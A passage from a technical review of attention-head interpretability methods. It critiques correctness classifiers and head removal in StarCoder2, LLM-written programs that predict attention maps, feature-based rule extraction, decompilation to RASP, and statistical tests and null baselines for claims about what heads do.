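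If the right answer in the end-of-line task is always a line break, as the task's name suggests, then StarCoder2's output is correct exactly when it is a line break. The classifier could then score well by detecting which token is coming, without any information about whether that token is right. Strings have no single right answer to detect in this way, and the classifier did worst on them. A test that includes places where a line break would be wrong could separate the two abilities.

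The paper does not compare the classifier with the model's own confidence, which is the probability StarCoder2 gives to the token it predicts. That comparison matters because the probability is available without storing any attention maps. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) found that the models it studied were well calibrated for single tokens, meaning that tokens with a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Confidence was much less reliable for whole lines. Only 52% of completed lines with an average token probability above 90% passed their tests.

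Modest differences in confidence would be enough to match AP-MAE's best result. Suppose a calibrated model gives half its predictions a probability of 95% and the other half 55%. Labelling the first half correct and the second half incorrect would identify 63% of the correct predictions and 90% of the incorrect ones, for an accuracy of 77% on balanced data. Nobody has published this comparison for StarCoder2 on AP-MAE's tasks, so confidence might do better or worse there.

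Studies disagree about whether other internal signals predict correctness better than a model's confidence does. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, to tell programs that pass their tests from programs that fail. They measured how often the probe and the model's confidence each ranked a passing program above a failing one for the same problem, where chance is 0.5. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe scored 0.677 and confidence scored 0.703. For DiffuCoder-7B, which revises a whole program in several passes, the probe scored slightly higher, 0.842 to 0.838, but on only 19 problems.

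By contrast, *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) found that a signal from the internal vectors of four models beat both the probability the models assigned to the code and the confidence they stated in words. Using this signal to choose among several programs improved the rate of correct solutions on one benchmark by 21.3% on average, compared with 17.7% for the best existing method. Both studies concern whole programs, for which confidence is less reliable than for single tokens, so they give little reason to assume that AP-MAE would beat confidence on its own tasks.

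A simpler description of the maps might work as well as AP-MAE. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) found that a few heads give more attention to preceding tokens when an answer is correct, and that averaging over all the heads in a layer largely hides this. Katzy and colleagues likewise found that their classifiers relied mostly on a small number of heads, which differed between tasks. They did not test simpler methods as baselines, so it is unclear how much the learned embeddings add.

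### Removing heads

Katzy and colleagues then used the classifiers to decide which heads to remove from StarCoder2. They ranked heads by their SHAP values, which divide a classifier's prediction among its inputs. A head's value is positive if its cluster moved the prediction towards "correct" and negative if its cluster moved the prediction towards "incorrect".

For each task, the researchers set the contributions of between 1 and 800 heads to zero. They took these heads from the positive extreme, the negative extreme or the middle of the ranking, or chose them at random. They tested each choice on 1,000 predictions that StarCoder2 had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong, then subtracted the number that became wrong from the number that became right.

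The largest net gain was 271 correct predictions out of 2,000, for the end of a line in the 15B model. Accuracy on this balanced set rose from 50% to 63.6%, which is the 13.6% increase reported in the abstract. For strings, the largest gain was 112 predictions, or 5.6 percentage points, in the 3B model.

The effect on ordinary code could be quite different, because a model that is usually right has more correct predictions to lose. The same net gain of 271 can arise in several ways. Here is what two of them would mean for a model that starts with an accuracy of 90%:

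| Wrong predictions corrected, of 1,000 | Right predictions lost, of 1,000 | Change on balanced data | Change from 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 271 | 0 | +13.6 points | +2.7 points |
| 371 | 100 | +13.6 points | −5.3 points |

The net figure alone cannot distinguish between these cases.

The gain may also be somewhat inflated, because it is the best result from many numbers of heads, and the researchers report no separate runs for choosing that number. With 1,000 predictions of each kind, the choice of inputs alone would typically shift the net count by about 20. Picking the best of 50 independent settings would add roughly 50 predictions on average, and less if the settings share inputs. This cannot explain a gain of 271, but it could account for a larger share of the gain of 112. Choosing the number of heads on half of the inputs and measuring the gain on the other half would have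 removed the problem.

Removing a few heads from either extreme improved accuracy, although removing positive heads should reduce it if they support correct predictions. Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits, or groups of components, compete to produce the answer and that removing some of them resolves the competition, but they say this needs more research. In the end-of-line task, where a line break is always correct, removing heads may instead improve accuracy simply by making StarCoder2 produce more line breaks.

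Part of the explanation may be that the researchers ranked heads by their average SHAP value, which can hide a strong effect. Suppose a head's map moves the prediction by +0.3 on half of the inputs, where it belongs to one cluster, and by −0.3 on the rest, where it belongs to another. The head separates correct from incorrect outputs well, but its average is zero, so it would count as neutral. In the plots for the end of a line, the differences between a head's clusters reach about 0.6, while the averages are at most a few hundredths.

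Removing many heads from either extreme made performance collapse. Every prediction that had been right became wrong, and none that had been wrong became right. The number of heads this took depended on the model and the task:

| Model | Task | Heads removed from the positive extreme | Heads removed from the negative extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | String | 200 | 100 |
| StarCoder2 3B | End of line | 400 | 200 |
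| StarCoder2 7B | String | about 200 | about 200 |
| StarCoder2 7B | End of line | about 400 | about 400 |

Removing random or neutral heads caused a more gradual decline. This contrast is the best evidence that the method picks out heads that matter to the model. It is less informative about the patterns themselves, because setting a head to zero removes everything it does on every input. The selected heads might also lie in layers where removing any head is especially harmful. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would test this.

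Miglani and colleagues also tried to use a signal read from a model to improve its code, with less success. They pushed DiffuCoder's internal vectors in the direction their probe associated with passing programs, rather than removing heads. The model solved 14 of 30 tasks, compared with 15 without the change and 5 when they pushed the vectors the opposite way. They suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" is too coarse to repair a program, because different mistakes need different edits.

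### Java, 256 tokens and correct outputs

Katzy and colleagues studied only Java, where a parser can find comparable places in the code with certainty. Extending the scan to ordinary language would be harder because sentences are often ambiguous, and the parser's mistakes would end up in the data.

The inputs were also only 256 tokens long, so a scan cannot find heads that retrieve information from thousands of tokens back, like those in Wu and colleagues' needle tests. AP-MAE needs much more computation for longer inputs because the number of patches grows with the square of the length. At the same patch size, a map of 1,024 tokens has 528 patches on or below the diagonal, compared with 36 for 256 tokens, and a map of 50,000 tokens has about 1.2 million. Larger patches would reduce the number, but each would have to summarise more detail.

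The researchers also trained AP-MAE only on maps from correct outputs, because they did not know whether mistakes come with unusual maps that could disrupt training. But the classifiers and the main scan used maps from incorrect outputs as well, and AP-MAE may describe those less accurately. The researchers suggest using AP-MAE to detect maps that deviate from those it was trained on. A simple first step would be to compare its reconstruction loss on maps from correct and incorrect outputs, but the paper does not report that comparison.

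## Programs that predict where a head will attend

Unlike AP-MAE's embeddings, which can show that two attention maps are alike, a program can predict the map a head will produce on a new text. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python functions that take a text and return a complete attention map.

This is a stricter test than giving the head a name. A researcher who calls something a "comma head" has not said whether it attends to every comma or only the latest, or what it does before the first comma appears. A program has to settle such questions:

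```python
def predict(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    for i in range(n):
        commas = [j for j in range(i) if tokens[j] == ","]
        A[i, commas[-1] if commas else 0] = 1
    return A
```

This example puts all of a token's attention on the most recent comma before it, or on the first token if no comma precedes it. These predictions may be wrong on a new text, and researchers can measure by how much. They can also replace the head's own attention map with the predicted one and see what changes in the model.

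A program that correctly predicts a head's attention map may still compute it differently from the head. For example, Hayes and colleagues let the programs use spaCy and NLTK, software libraries for analysing grammar that attention heads cannot access.

### Writing 1,664 programs

The study covered every head in four models: 144 in BERT-base, 144 in GPT-2 small, 704 in TinyLlama-1.1B and 672 in Llama-3.2-3B. For each head, the procedure was the same:

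1. The researchers recorded the head's maps on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories.
2. They kept the largest 2.5% of the weights, listed the pairs of tokens these connect, and put the list into a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.
3. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, wrote a program to reproduce the maps. The researchers checked that it ran and scored it by the Jensen–Shannon measure that Clark and colleagues had used to compare heads. Programs that failed to run got the worst possible score.
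4. They showed Claude the texts on which the program had done best and worst, and asked for one revision.
5. They kept whichever version did better on held-out stories.

The library came from fewer than 4,000 candidate programs and cost about $150, or nine cents per head. This is cheap enough to apply the method to every head in a small model.

The second step probably favours simple programs. In a 100-token text, a causal map has 5,050 weights on or below the diagonal, and 2.5% of them is about 126. If the head has a strong attention sink, up to 100 of those 126 are in the first column, so Claude gets very little information about whatever else the head does.

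### The overlap score

To report how well a program fits, Hayes and colleagues used intersection over union, which measures the overlap between the real map A and the predicted map Â:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,\hat{A})=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the program predicts weights of 1, 0 and 0. The minimums for each token are 0.8, 0 and 0, which sum to 0.8. The maximums are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, which sum to 1.2. The score is 0.8 / 1.2 ≈ 0.67.

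The score is lower than the share of attention the program gets right, which is 80% here. Each row sums to 1 in both maps, so the minimums and maximums in a row always add up to 2. If the two maps agree on a share o of the attention, the score is therefore o / (2 − o). For the program that always picks the first token, o is simply the share of attention that the first token receives:

| Attention on the first token | Score of "first token only" |
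|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 |

A program that ignores the text thus scores highly on a head with a strong sink. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that the first token received 52% of all attention on a set of web pages, and the largest weight in 76% of rows. In such a model, a program that always puts all attention on the first token would average at least 0.35 across all heads, the score if every head had an equally strong sink. The average could approach 0.52 if some heads attended only to the first token and the others never did.

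A program can score well and still miss the part of the attention map that matters. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, a program that predicts only the attention sink on that token can score 0.82 and still miss nearly all of the head's output.

### How well the programs fit

Hayes and colleagues compared the programs with three baselines, which were attending to a random token in each row, attending to the same random column in every row, and spreading attention evenly. The best program for each head clearly beat all three in every model. These baselines are easy to beat when a head has an attention sink, meaning that it attends mostly to the first token, because a randomly chosen column is rarely the first.

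The best program for each head scored 69% on average in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3.2-3B. Hayes and colleagues also mention scores of up to 99%, but these are a poor guide to how a typical head scores.

Despite these averages, the programs fit a substantial fraction of heads poorly, scoring below 40%. An appendix describes the scores in Llama-3.2-3B as "generally moderate" and contrasts them with closer matches in GPT-2, which seems inconsistent with Llama's higher average.

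The averages rise with model size, and Hayes and colleagues suggest that heads in larger models perform narrower functions that are easier to describe. Stronger attention sinks would produce the same trend. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 models of very different sizes and found more sinks in the larger ones. The three left-to-right models in Hayes and colleagues' study also differ in family as well as size. Scoring a "first token only" program on every head and subtracting the result would show how much of the trend remains.

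The programs fit BERT worst. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to BERT's bidirectional attention, which gives each token more places to attend and makes the attention maps harder to capture in a short program.

The language model also sorted the programs into six categories. In GPT-2, programs that attend mainly to the first token best described a substantial fraction of heads, while grammatical programs accounted for a larger share in the middle layers. Programs in the same category can still behave differently, since many of the first-token programs do something else on particular words.

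### Programs written for other heads

After writing a program for each head, Hayes and colleagues tried every program on every head in the same model. For many heads, the best fit was a program written for a different head. The search included each head's own program, so it could not produce a worse fit, but they found that it consistently produced a better one.

One possible explanation is that many heads behave alike. If 300 heads in TinyLlama attend mostly to the first token, and Claude wrote 300 slightly different programs for that behaviour, a head's own program would be its best predictor only about once in 300 times, even if all the programs were good. Hayes and colleagues favour this explanation and conclude that some programs are general enough to describe several heads. If so, the result is evidence of recurrence, because one explicit rule predicts the attention maps of many heads.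 In Llama-3.2-3B, a small set of programs recurred across nearly all layers.

A program written for one head may predict another head's attention well because a library of hundreds of programs is likely to contain a close match for almost any attention map by chance. Suppose a head gives 0.72 of its attention to the first token and 0.28 to the previous one. The program written for that head predicts attention only to the first token and scores 0.56. A program written for another head splits attention 0.7 to 0.3 between the same tokens and scores 0.96. The two heads do have roughly similar attention patterns, but the second program scores higher because its constants are close to the first head's actual weights.

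Both explanations can be partly true. Choosing each head's program on some texts and scoring it on others would remove any advantage that came from chance features of the texts used to choose it. Scoring on a different kind of text, such as computer code, would be a harder test, because a program whose constants happen to suit simple stories should lose its advantage over one that follows the head's rule. The number of different winning programs also matters. If 20 programs cover 700 heads, shared behaviour is the better explanation, whereas 500 different winners would suggest selection.

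### Replacing heads with programs

Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads' attention maps with the programs' predictions while the models processed text. Each head still computed its own value vectors and copied through its own OV circuit, so the test concerns only where the head attends. They began with the heads whose programs fitted best and worked down the ranking.

Replacing 25% of heads with programs raised perplexity on TinyStories by as little as 16%, whereas replacing only 5% of TinyLlama's heads with a simple positional pattern raised its perplexity by more than 1,000%. When the researchers inserted programs one at a time, better-fitting programs caused smaller increases in perplexity, with a rank correlation stronger than 0.9 in every model.

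The researchers also tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, everyday situations, and cause and effect. Replacing up to 30–40% of heads with programs did not significantly reduce accuracy. These questions differ from the TinyStories text used to write the programs, so the programs were also useful outside that dataset.

A model may do well after programs replace some of its heads because it did not need those heads. Deleting the same heads can test for this, and giving each head a program from the wrong category can test whether the program's details matter. If a program captures what a head does, the model should perform better with it than with the head deleted or given the wrong program.

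When a head does little, deleting it is the harder of the two baselines to beat, because a wrong attention map can add unwanted information. This may have happened when Guan and colleagues spread the attention of BERT's "vertical" heads evenly. It may also explain why the positional pattern did so badly in TinyLlama. That poor result makes the positional pattern a weak standard for judging the programs.

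Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many high-scoring programs are not very complex. Some models improved at question answering after the first heads were replaced with programs, which the researchers suggest may resemble the effect of removing heads. They began with the heads that the programs fit best, many of which probably attend mostly to the first token. If such a head contributes little, the model should perform about as well without it as with an accurate program in its place. In that case, the replacement test can show that the program does no harm, but not that it captures anything the model uses.

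Sok and colleagues removed the 25% of heads with the strongest attention sinks from Llama-3.1-8B. Average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 67.3% to 63.1%, although perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55. Another pruning method raised perplexity only to 10.75 but reduced accuracy to 57.2%, so the two measures can rank methods in opposite orders. Because removing sink heads affected accuracy less than perplexity in this case, stable accuracy with 30–40% of heads replaced is weaker evidence for the programs than a small rise in perplexity.

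However, a head with a strong sink is not always dispensable. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of finding inactive heads in 14 models. For each input, they deleted the heads that a measure picked out, and they checked how many they could remove while keeping accuracy on the MMLU exam within one percentage point of the original. They could remove about 12% of heads on average using the best measure for each model, but fewer than 5% when they chose heads by their attention to the first token. The size of a head's output relative to others in its layer was usually a better guide.

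In Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models Hayes and colleagues studied, the figure was only about 8%. They replaced a much larger share of heads, so inactive heads may not account for all of their success in that model. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different questions and different standards for an acceptable loss.

Researchers could also compare each program with the head's own average attention map, which is the same for every text. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced the attention maps in BERT and two similar models with these averages. Replacing every map lowered performance on six tasks by 8% on average, while replacing half of them usually lowered it little or not at all. The models that had performed best before the replacement lost the most.

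Replacing attention maps with fixed averages can preserve much of the performance that is lost when the heads are deleted. In one model tested by Hassid and colleagues, F1 for finding names in a text was 0.92 with the original maps, 0.89 with average maps and 0.57 with all the heads deleted. They trained a new classifier on each altered model's internal vectors, which may have compensated for some of the damage, and they did not test left-to-right models. Still, a program that predicts attention from the text should perform better than a fixed map. If it doesn't, the evidence supports only the average shape of the attention, not the program's rules about particular words.

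### Rules for what a head writes

The programs predict where a head attends but not what it copies. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that describe both. They worked with features, directions in a model's internal vectors that often correspond to a recognisable word or topic. A network called a sparse autoencoder finds features by learning to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

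The researchers trained one on the output of every head in GPT-2 small, with a dictionary of 2,048 features each. For the vectors entering the heads, they used existing autoencoders with 24,576 features. Each rule explains when an output feature u becomes active, using one feature q of the attending token and one feature k of an earlier token. It combines two numbers:

$$\text{attention score}(q,k)=d_q^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,d_k,\qquad \text{value score}(k)=d_k^{\top}W_V^{\top}u$$

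Here d is the direction of an input feature. The attention score measures how strongly q makes the head attend to k, and the value score measures how much k then contributes to u. If both scores are positive, k, q and u form a skip-gram rule, written "[k] … [q] → u". For example, one first-layer feature becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier.

Absence rules describe features that some words suppress. Another first-layer feature is active at "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but not if the address contains "twitter". The word "twitter" suppresses the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://". It has a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 compared with 0.079), but its value score is slightly negative (−0.007 compared with 0.119). If the head gives "://" a weight of 0.6, "://" contributes 0.6 × 0.119 = 0.071 to the feature. If "twitter" takes half of that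 weight, their combined contribution is 0.3 × 0.119 − 0.3 × 0.007 = 0.034.

A third type, the counting rule, depends on how often something appears. For example, one first-layer feature tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times.

Each output feature has about 604 million possible pairs of input features, so Friedman and colleagues considered only 10,000 of them. They took the 100 earlier-token features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 attending-token features with the highest attention scores. They ranked the pairs either by the product of the two scores or by a gradient, which estimates how much each pair affects the output feature on a small set of texts. They then tested the highest-ranked pairs as rules, predicting that the output feature would be active whenever at least one rule matched.

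About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most of the features well. Ranking by gradient found more of the active cases with fewer rules, but also produced more false positives. The rules worked best in early layers. Features in later layers needed more rules, and even then the rules described them less accurately.

Absence rules were common too. More than a quarter of first-layer features had a distractor, an input feature like "twitter" that attracts more attention than the main one and has a negative value score. Across all layers, most features had one. To check that distractors matter, Friedman and colleagues added a distracting word to the start of texts that had activated a first-layer feature. The feature became less active, and adding more copies of the word weakened it further. Someone who looks only at texts that activate a feature is unlikely to notice such a rule, because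 those texts usually don't contain the distractor.

The accuracy test was fairly easy because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with randomly chosen places where the feature was inactive. Few random places end in "then", so the rule "active at every 'then'" would score almost as well as the rule that also requires an earlier "If". Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours rules that match too often. A harder version would include places that end in "then" without an earlier "If".

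Their search also assumes that a head copies the content of the same feature that attracts its attention. This is false for a previous-token head, which attends by position but copies information about the word at that position. Rules based on single pairs of features cannot express how several pairs jointly affect attention, for example when a matching word attracts attention only if it is nearby. A list of 100 rules may be accurate, but it is not a short explanation.

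### Programs recovered from the weights

Friedman and colleagues derived candidate rules from a head's weights, while Hayes and colleagues gave Claude only the head's attention maps. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) turned the weights of an entire model into a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, such as selecting earlier tokens and averaging information from them.

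In the first layer, their method splits each head's attention scores into four parts, one for each pairing of the attending token's identity or position with the other token's identity or position. It treats later layers the same way. The resulting program reproduces the model exactly if the model's normalisation steps can be replaced by linear ones, but its size grows exponentially with the number of layers. The researchers therefore removed every part they could while the program still made the same predictions as the model. They accepted a program if it agreed with the model at every tested position in at least 90% of inputs.

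This method worked for many small models that Huang and colleagues had trained on formal tasks and that could handle inputs longer than those in training. The recovered programs included one that finds the most frequent symbol by counting, one that copies text with an induction head and one that tracks open brackets. These programs reveal more about how a model computes its answer than a Python function fitted to attention maps does, because they come from the model's own operations. But the method failed on models that could not handle longer inputs, and Huang and colleagues did not apply it to models trained on ordinary language.

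## Statistical tests and null comparisons

Most methods for finding attention patterns return a label, a group or a score for every head, even if the head has learned nothing relevant. A score can be high by chance, or because a few unusual texts raise the average. A head may attend to a fixed position that often holds the right token, and an attention sink can hide or imitate other behaviour. In a search over several hundred heads, one will always fit best, even if none has learned the pattern. Each statistical test or null comparison can rule out only some of these explanations.

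### One score for every role

Early studies of BERT used a different measure and cut-off for almost every kind of head. *The heads hypothesis* (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2021) replaced these with one score and a test of whether its average is high enough. For each role, the paper defined an attention sieve, the set of tokens that a head with that role should attend to from the current token. The sieve contains the tokens at most two positions away for a "local" head; the words that a parser links to the current one for a "syntactic" head; the tokens in the same sentence for a "block" head; and BERT's special markers for a "delimiter" head.

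The sieve bias compares the average weight on the sieve's tokens with the average weight on all tokens:

$$\beta_h^f(t,I)=\frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\alpha_h(t,s)}{\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t'\in I}\alpha_h(t,t')}$$

Here S is the sieve for role f at token t, I is the text, and α is the attention weight that head h gives from one token to another. Suppose a text has 20 tokens, the sieve contains 2 of them, and the head gives those two tokens a total of 0.4 of its attention. The average weight is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 in the sieve and 1 / 20 = 0.05 overall, so the score is 0.2 / 0.05 = 4. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1 for every role.

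Pande and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on four tasks and scored each of its 144 heads on 1,000 texts per task. They then ran a one-sided test of whether the mean score exceeds a threshold τ, which they set at 3:

$$z=\frac{\bar\beta-\tau}{s/\sqrt{N}}$$

The numerator is the average score minus the threshold of 3, s is the standard deviation of the scores, and N is the number of texts. If z is above 1.645, the head gets the role, because an average this high would occur less than 5% of the time if the true mean were 3 or lower.

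This test matters because the scores vary widely between texts. Pande and colleagues show a head whose average would earn it a role at a cut-off of 3, although the test does not support that conclusion. Two invented heads illustrate what the test can catch:

| Texts scoring 2 | Texts scoring 24 | Average | z | Gets the role? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 50 | 3.10 | 0.7 | No |
| 930 | 70 | 3.54 | 3.0 | Yes |

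The first head averages above 3 only because of 50 extreme texts, and another sample could easily put its average below 3. But the second head passes the test even though it scores below 3 on 93% of texts. The test protects against an unrepresentative sample, but not against a mean that depends on a few inputs. The share of texts on which a head scores above 3 would measure consistency more directly.

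Many heads met the criteria for several roles. On average across the four tasks, 73% of heads were delimiter heads and 9% had no role. Of the syntactic heads, 71% were also local, and one head in a middle layer had eight of the nine roles in a finer classification. Heads that link verbs and their subjects often attended to the next token, and heads for direct objects often attended to the previous one. Because related words are often neighbours, a head that responds only to distance can pass the syntactic test. The test has no equivalent of the fixed-offset baseline that Clark and colleagues used.

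### What the threshold hides

Researchers still have to choose the threshold. Pande and colleagues chose 3 because it was the first whole number above the average of all their scores, about 2.8. The highest possible score depends on the sieve, although they argue that 3 has the same meaning for every role. A head with all its attention in the sieve scores |I| / |S|. With five tokens in a local sieve, a head needs to put 0.75 of its attention there to score 3 in a 20-token text, but only 0.15 in a 100-token text.

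The ceiling is a bigger problem for block heads. In a text of two sentences, a head that never attends outside the current sentence averages a score of about 2 over all tokens, however long each sentence is, so no head should reach 3 under the formula. Pande and colleagues still found block heads in all three tasks with paired sentences, possibly because their token counts included the padding that fills short texts to a fixed length, which would raise every score.

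A sink can hide a head's role as well as lower its template score. Suppose a head in a 20-token text gives 0.8 of its attention to a separator and 0.2 to the five local tokens. Its local score is 0.8, below the score of 1 for a head that attends evenly to every token. If the researcher drops the separator and rescales the remaining attention to sum to 1, the local score rises to 3.8.

Left-to-right models need a further change to the formula, which should count only the tokens that the current one can attend to. The sixth token in a 20-token text can attend to only six tokens, so an even spread gives each one a weight of 1/6. Dividing by the average over all 20 positions would give any sieve among those six a score of 3.3, even though the attention is evenly spread.

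### Correcting for the search

A head without a role has up to a 5% chance of passing each test. Pande and colleagues tested 144 heads for 15 combinations of role and task, leaving out the block role for the single-sentence task, where it does not apply. That makes 2,160 tests, which would produce up to 108 false positives on average if no head had a role. Pande and colleagues describe no correction for multiple testing.

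The number of false positives is probably much lower than 108, which would be expected only if every head had a true mean of exactly 3. Such a head would get a p-value between 0.05 and 0.95 in 90% of samples and pass by mistake in 5%, a ratio of 18 to 1. The ratio is even higher for heads with lower means. Only 1.8% of Pande and colleagues' p-values, about 39, were between 0.05 and 0.95, which suggests about two false positives. The choice of threshold probably affects their results far more than the number of tests does.

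*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper describes a similar experiment on a BERT model with random weights, in which some of the model's internal measurements correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive.

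The simplest way to correct for multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020) studied attention in protein models and reported the best head for each property, so it divided by the number of heads. For 144 heads, the level becomes 0.00035, and z must exceed 3.4 instead of 1.645.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass, rather than the chance of any false positive at all. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of m values with 0.05 × k / m. The last one at or below its limit passes, along with all the smaller ones:

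| p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Uncorrected | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 0.012 | 0.02 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 0.025 | 0.03 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 0.045 | 0.04 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 0.200 | 0.05 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026), which examines attention in models of gene activity, applied this procedure to 95 tests, and 63 remained significant. A significant result can still have little practical value. The same study found that attention between pairs of genes added almost nothing to the accuracy of its predictions.

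Reporting the best head out of many also inflates its score, even when nobody calculates a p-value. If 144 heads all had the same true score, the highest measured score would still be about 2.6 standard errors above it. To account for this, researchers can choose the best head on some texts and report its score on others. They can also apply the same search to the baseline, as Htut and colleagues did when they compared the best head in BERT with the best head in an untrained copy.

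### What each comparison removes

A threshold such as 3 is arbitrary, but researchers can instead measure what score a head gets when the claimed pattern should be absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a test. It runs the whole analysis on B null models and counts how many score at least as high as the real one:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of null scores}\ge\text{real score}}{B+1}$$

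With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. That is below the 0.05 threshold for one head chosen in advance, but a Bonferroni correction for 144 heads would require at least 2,879 null models. One can instead record the highest score of any head in each null model and compare the real model's best head with those scores. Twenty null models can then be enough, because each null score is also the highest of 144.

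The result depends on what the null comparison changes. Four common versions remove different things:

| Comparison | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Grammar, meaning and most repetition | Trained weights, token positions, sinks |
| Shuffled text | Word order and grammar | Trained weights, the same words and repetitions, token positions, sinks |
| Random target positions | The link between attention and the claimed targets | The text and how sharply the head focuses its attention |
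| Untrained model | Everything the model learned | The text, the architecture and the causal mask |

A pattern that persists on random tokens does not depend on meaning, but the model may still have learned it. Attention sinks persist in most heads, as did the strong diagonal that Katzy and colleagues found in StarCoder2. A head that attends to earlier copies of a word can still do so in shuffled text, but shuffling removes the sentence structure that a head needs to link verbs to their objects.

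Comparing the claimed targets with random positions in the same text shows whether a head attends more to those targets than to other tokens. If the real targets are usually nearby, a head can pass this test just by attending to nearby tokens, because random positions are usually farther away. A previous-token head, for example, would then appear to track grammar. Choosing random positions at the same distances as the real targets controls for this.

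*PhysSAE* (2026) describes the same weakness in a study of neural networks that solve physics equations. Shuffling a quantity across points in space destroys its smoothness, so every smooth quantity passes the test. The study instead compared each result with results from untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, and required it to exceed their 95th percentile. For a claim about English grammar, a language model trained only on computer code could provide a similar comparison.

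Untrained models are a weak baseline because their attention is usually spread almost evenly, so nearly any focused head beats them. *BERTology Meets Biology* counted only attention weights above a threshold, and neither a randomly initialised model nor one trained on shuffled proteins produced any. The study therefore kept the trained model's attention weights but shuffled them within each row, so that (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.0) might become (0.2, 0.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1). The shuffled map is as focused as the original but points to arbitrary positions. Like other forms of random targets, it destroys any preference for nearby tokens.

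### When random models score well

An untrained model can also be a strong baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes to predict from BERT's internal vectors whether a film review was positive, and did the same for 100 copies of the model with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. In a similar test for parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. Models with random weights still preserve information about the input words, which is much of what a probe needs to predict the answer.

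Automatic descriptions have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the internal vectors of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts were tokens that activated the feature.

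Heap and colleagues compared the trained models with three kinds of random model. One had the weights from before training. The other two had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and one of these kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so repeated tokens had different vectors.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, where the random versions scored lower. A good description was therefore no evidence that a feature came from training.

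Features in the random models typically responded to one token or a few, which made them easy to describe, while features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues measured this range with the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens, which is low when a single token accounts for most of the activity. They argue that the average description score cannot establish that sparse autoencoders find anything beyond what a random model contains, but they do not claim that the autoencoders find nothing more.

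This result also applies to attention heads when researchers score them similarly, as Cho and colleagues did with their descriptions of QK directions. Attention maps differ because a random head usually has no focused pattern to describe. A template detector would give such a head a low score, but a score for how well a program predicts its map could be very high. A one-line program that spreads attention evenly would reproduce an even map almost perfectly. The overlap measure that Hayes and colleagues used might therefore make an untrained model look easier to explain than a trained one.

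*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) looked for heads whose OV weights map words to related words, such as countries to their capitals, and ran the same test on random matrices. A head passed if its weights did this for at least 15% of the pairs in a relation. The random matrices had the same average and spread as the weights in each layer. None of them passed in five models, including Llama-3.1-70B. In GPT-2 XL, 5 of 1,200 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the trained heads.

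Chance is therefore a poor explanation for most of those 250 heads. But the random matrices were an imperfect match, because matrices of independent random numbers lack the few very strong directions that a trained matrix usually has. A stricter test would keep the strengths from the trained matrix's singular value decomposition and randomise only the directions.

### Patterns that follow from position

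Even a trained attention head can produce a regular pattern that doesn't depend on the content of the text. Hassid and colleagues replaced the real attention maps with fixed averages. About 90% of these averages had a diagonal, and about 40% of heads put most of their weight on BERT's special tokens.

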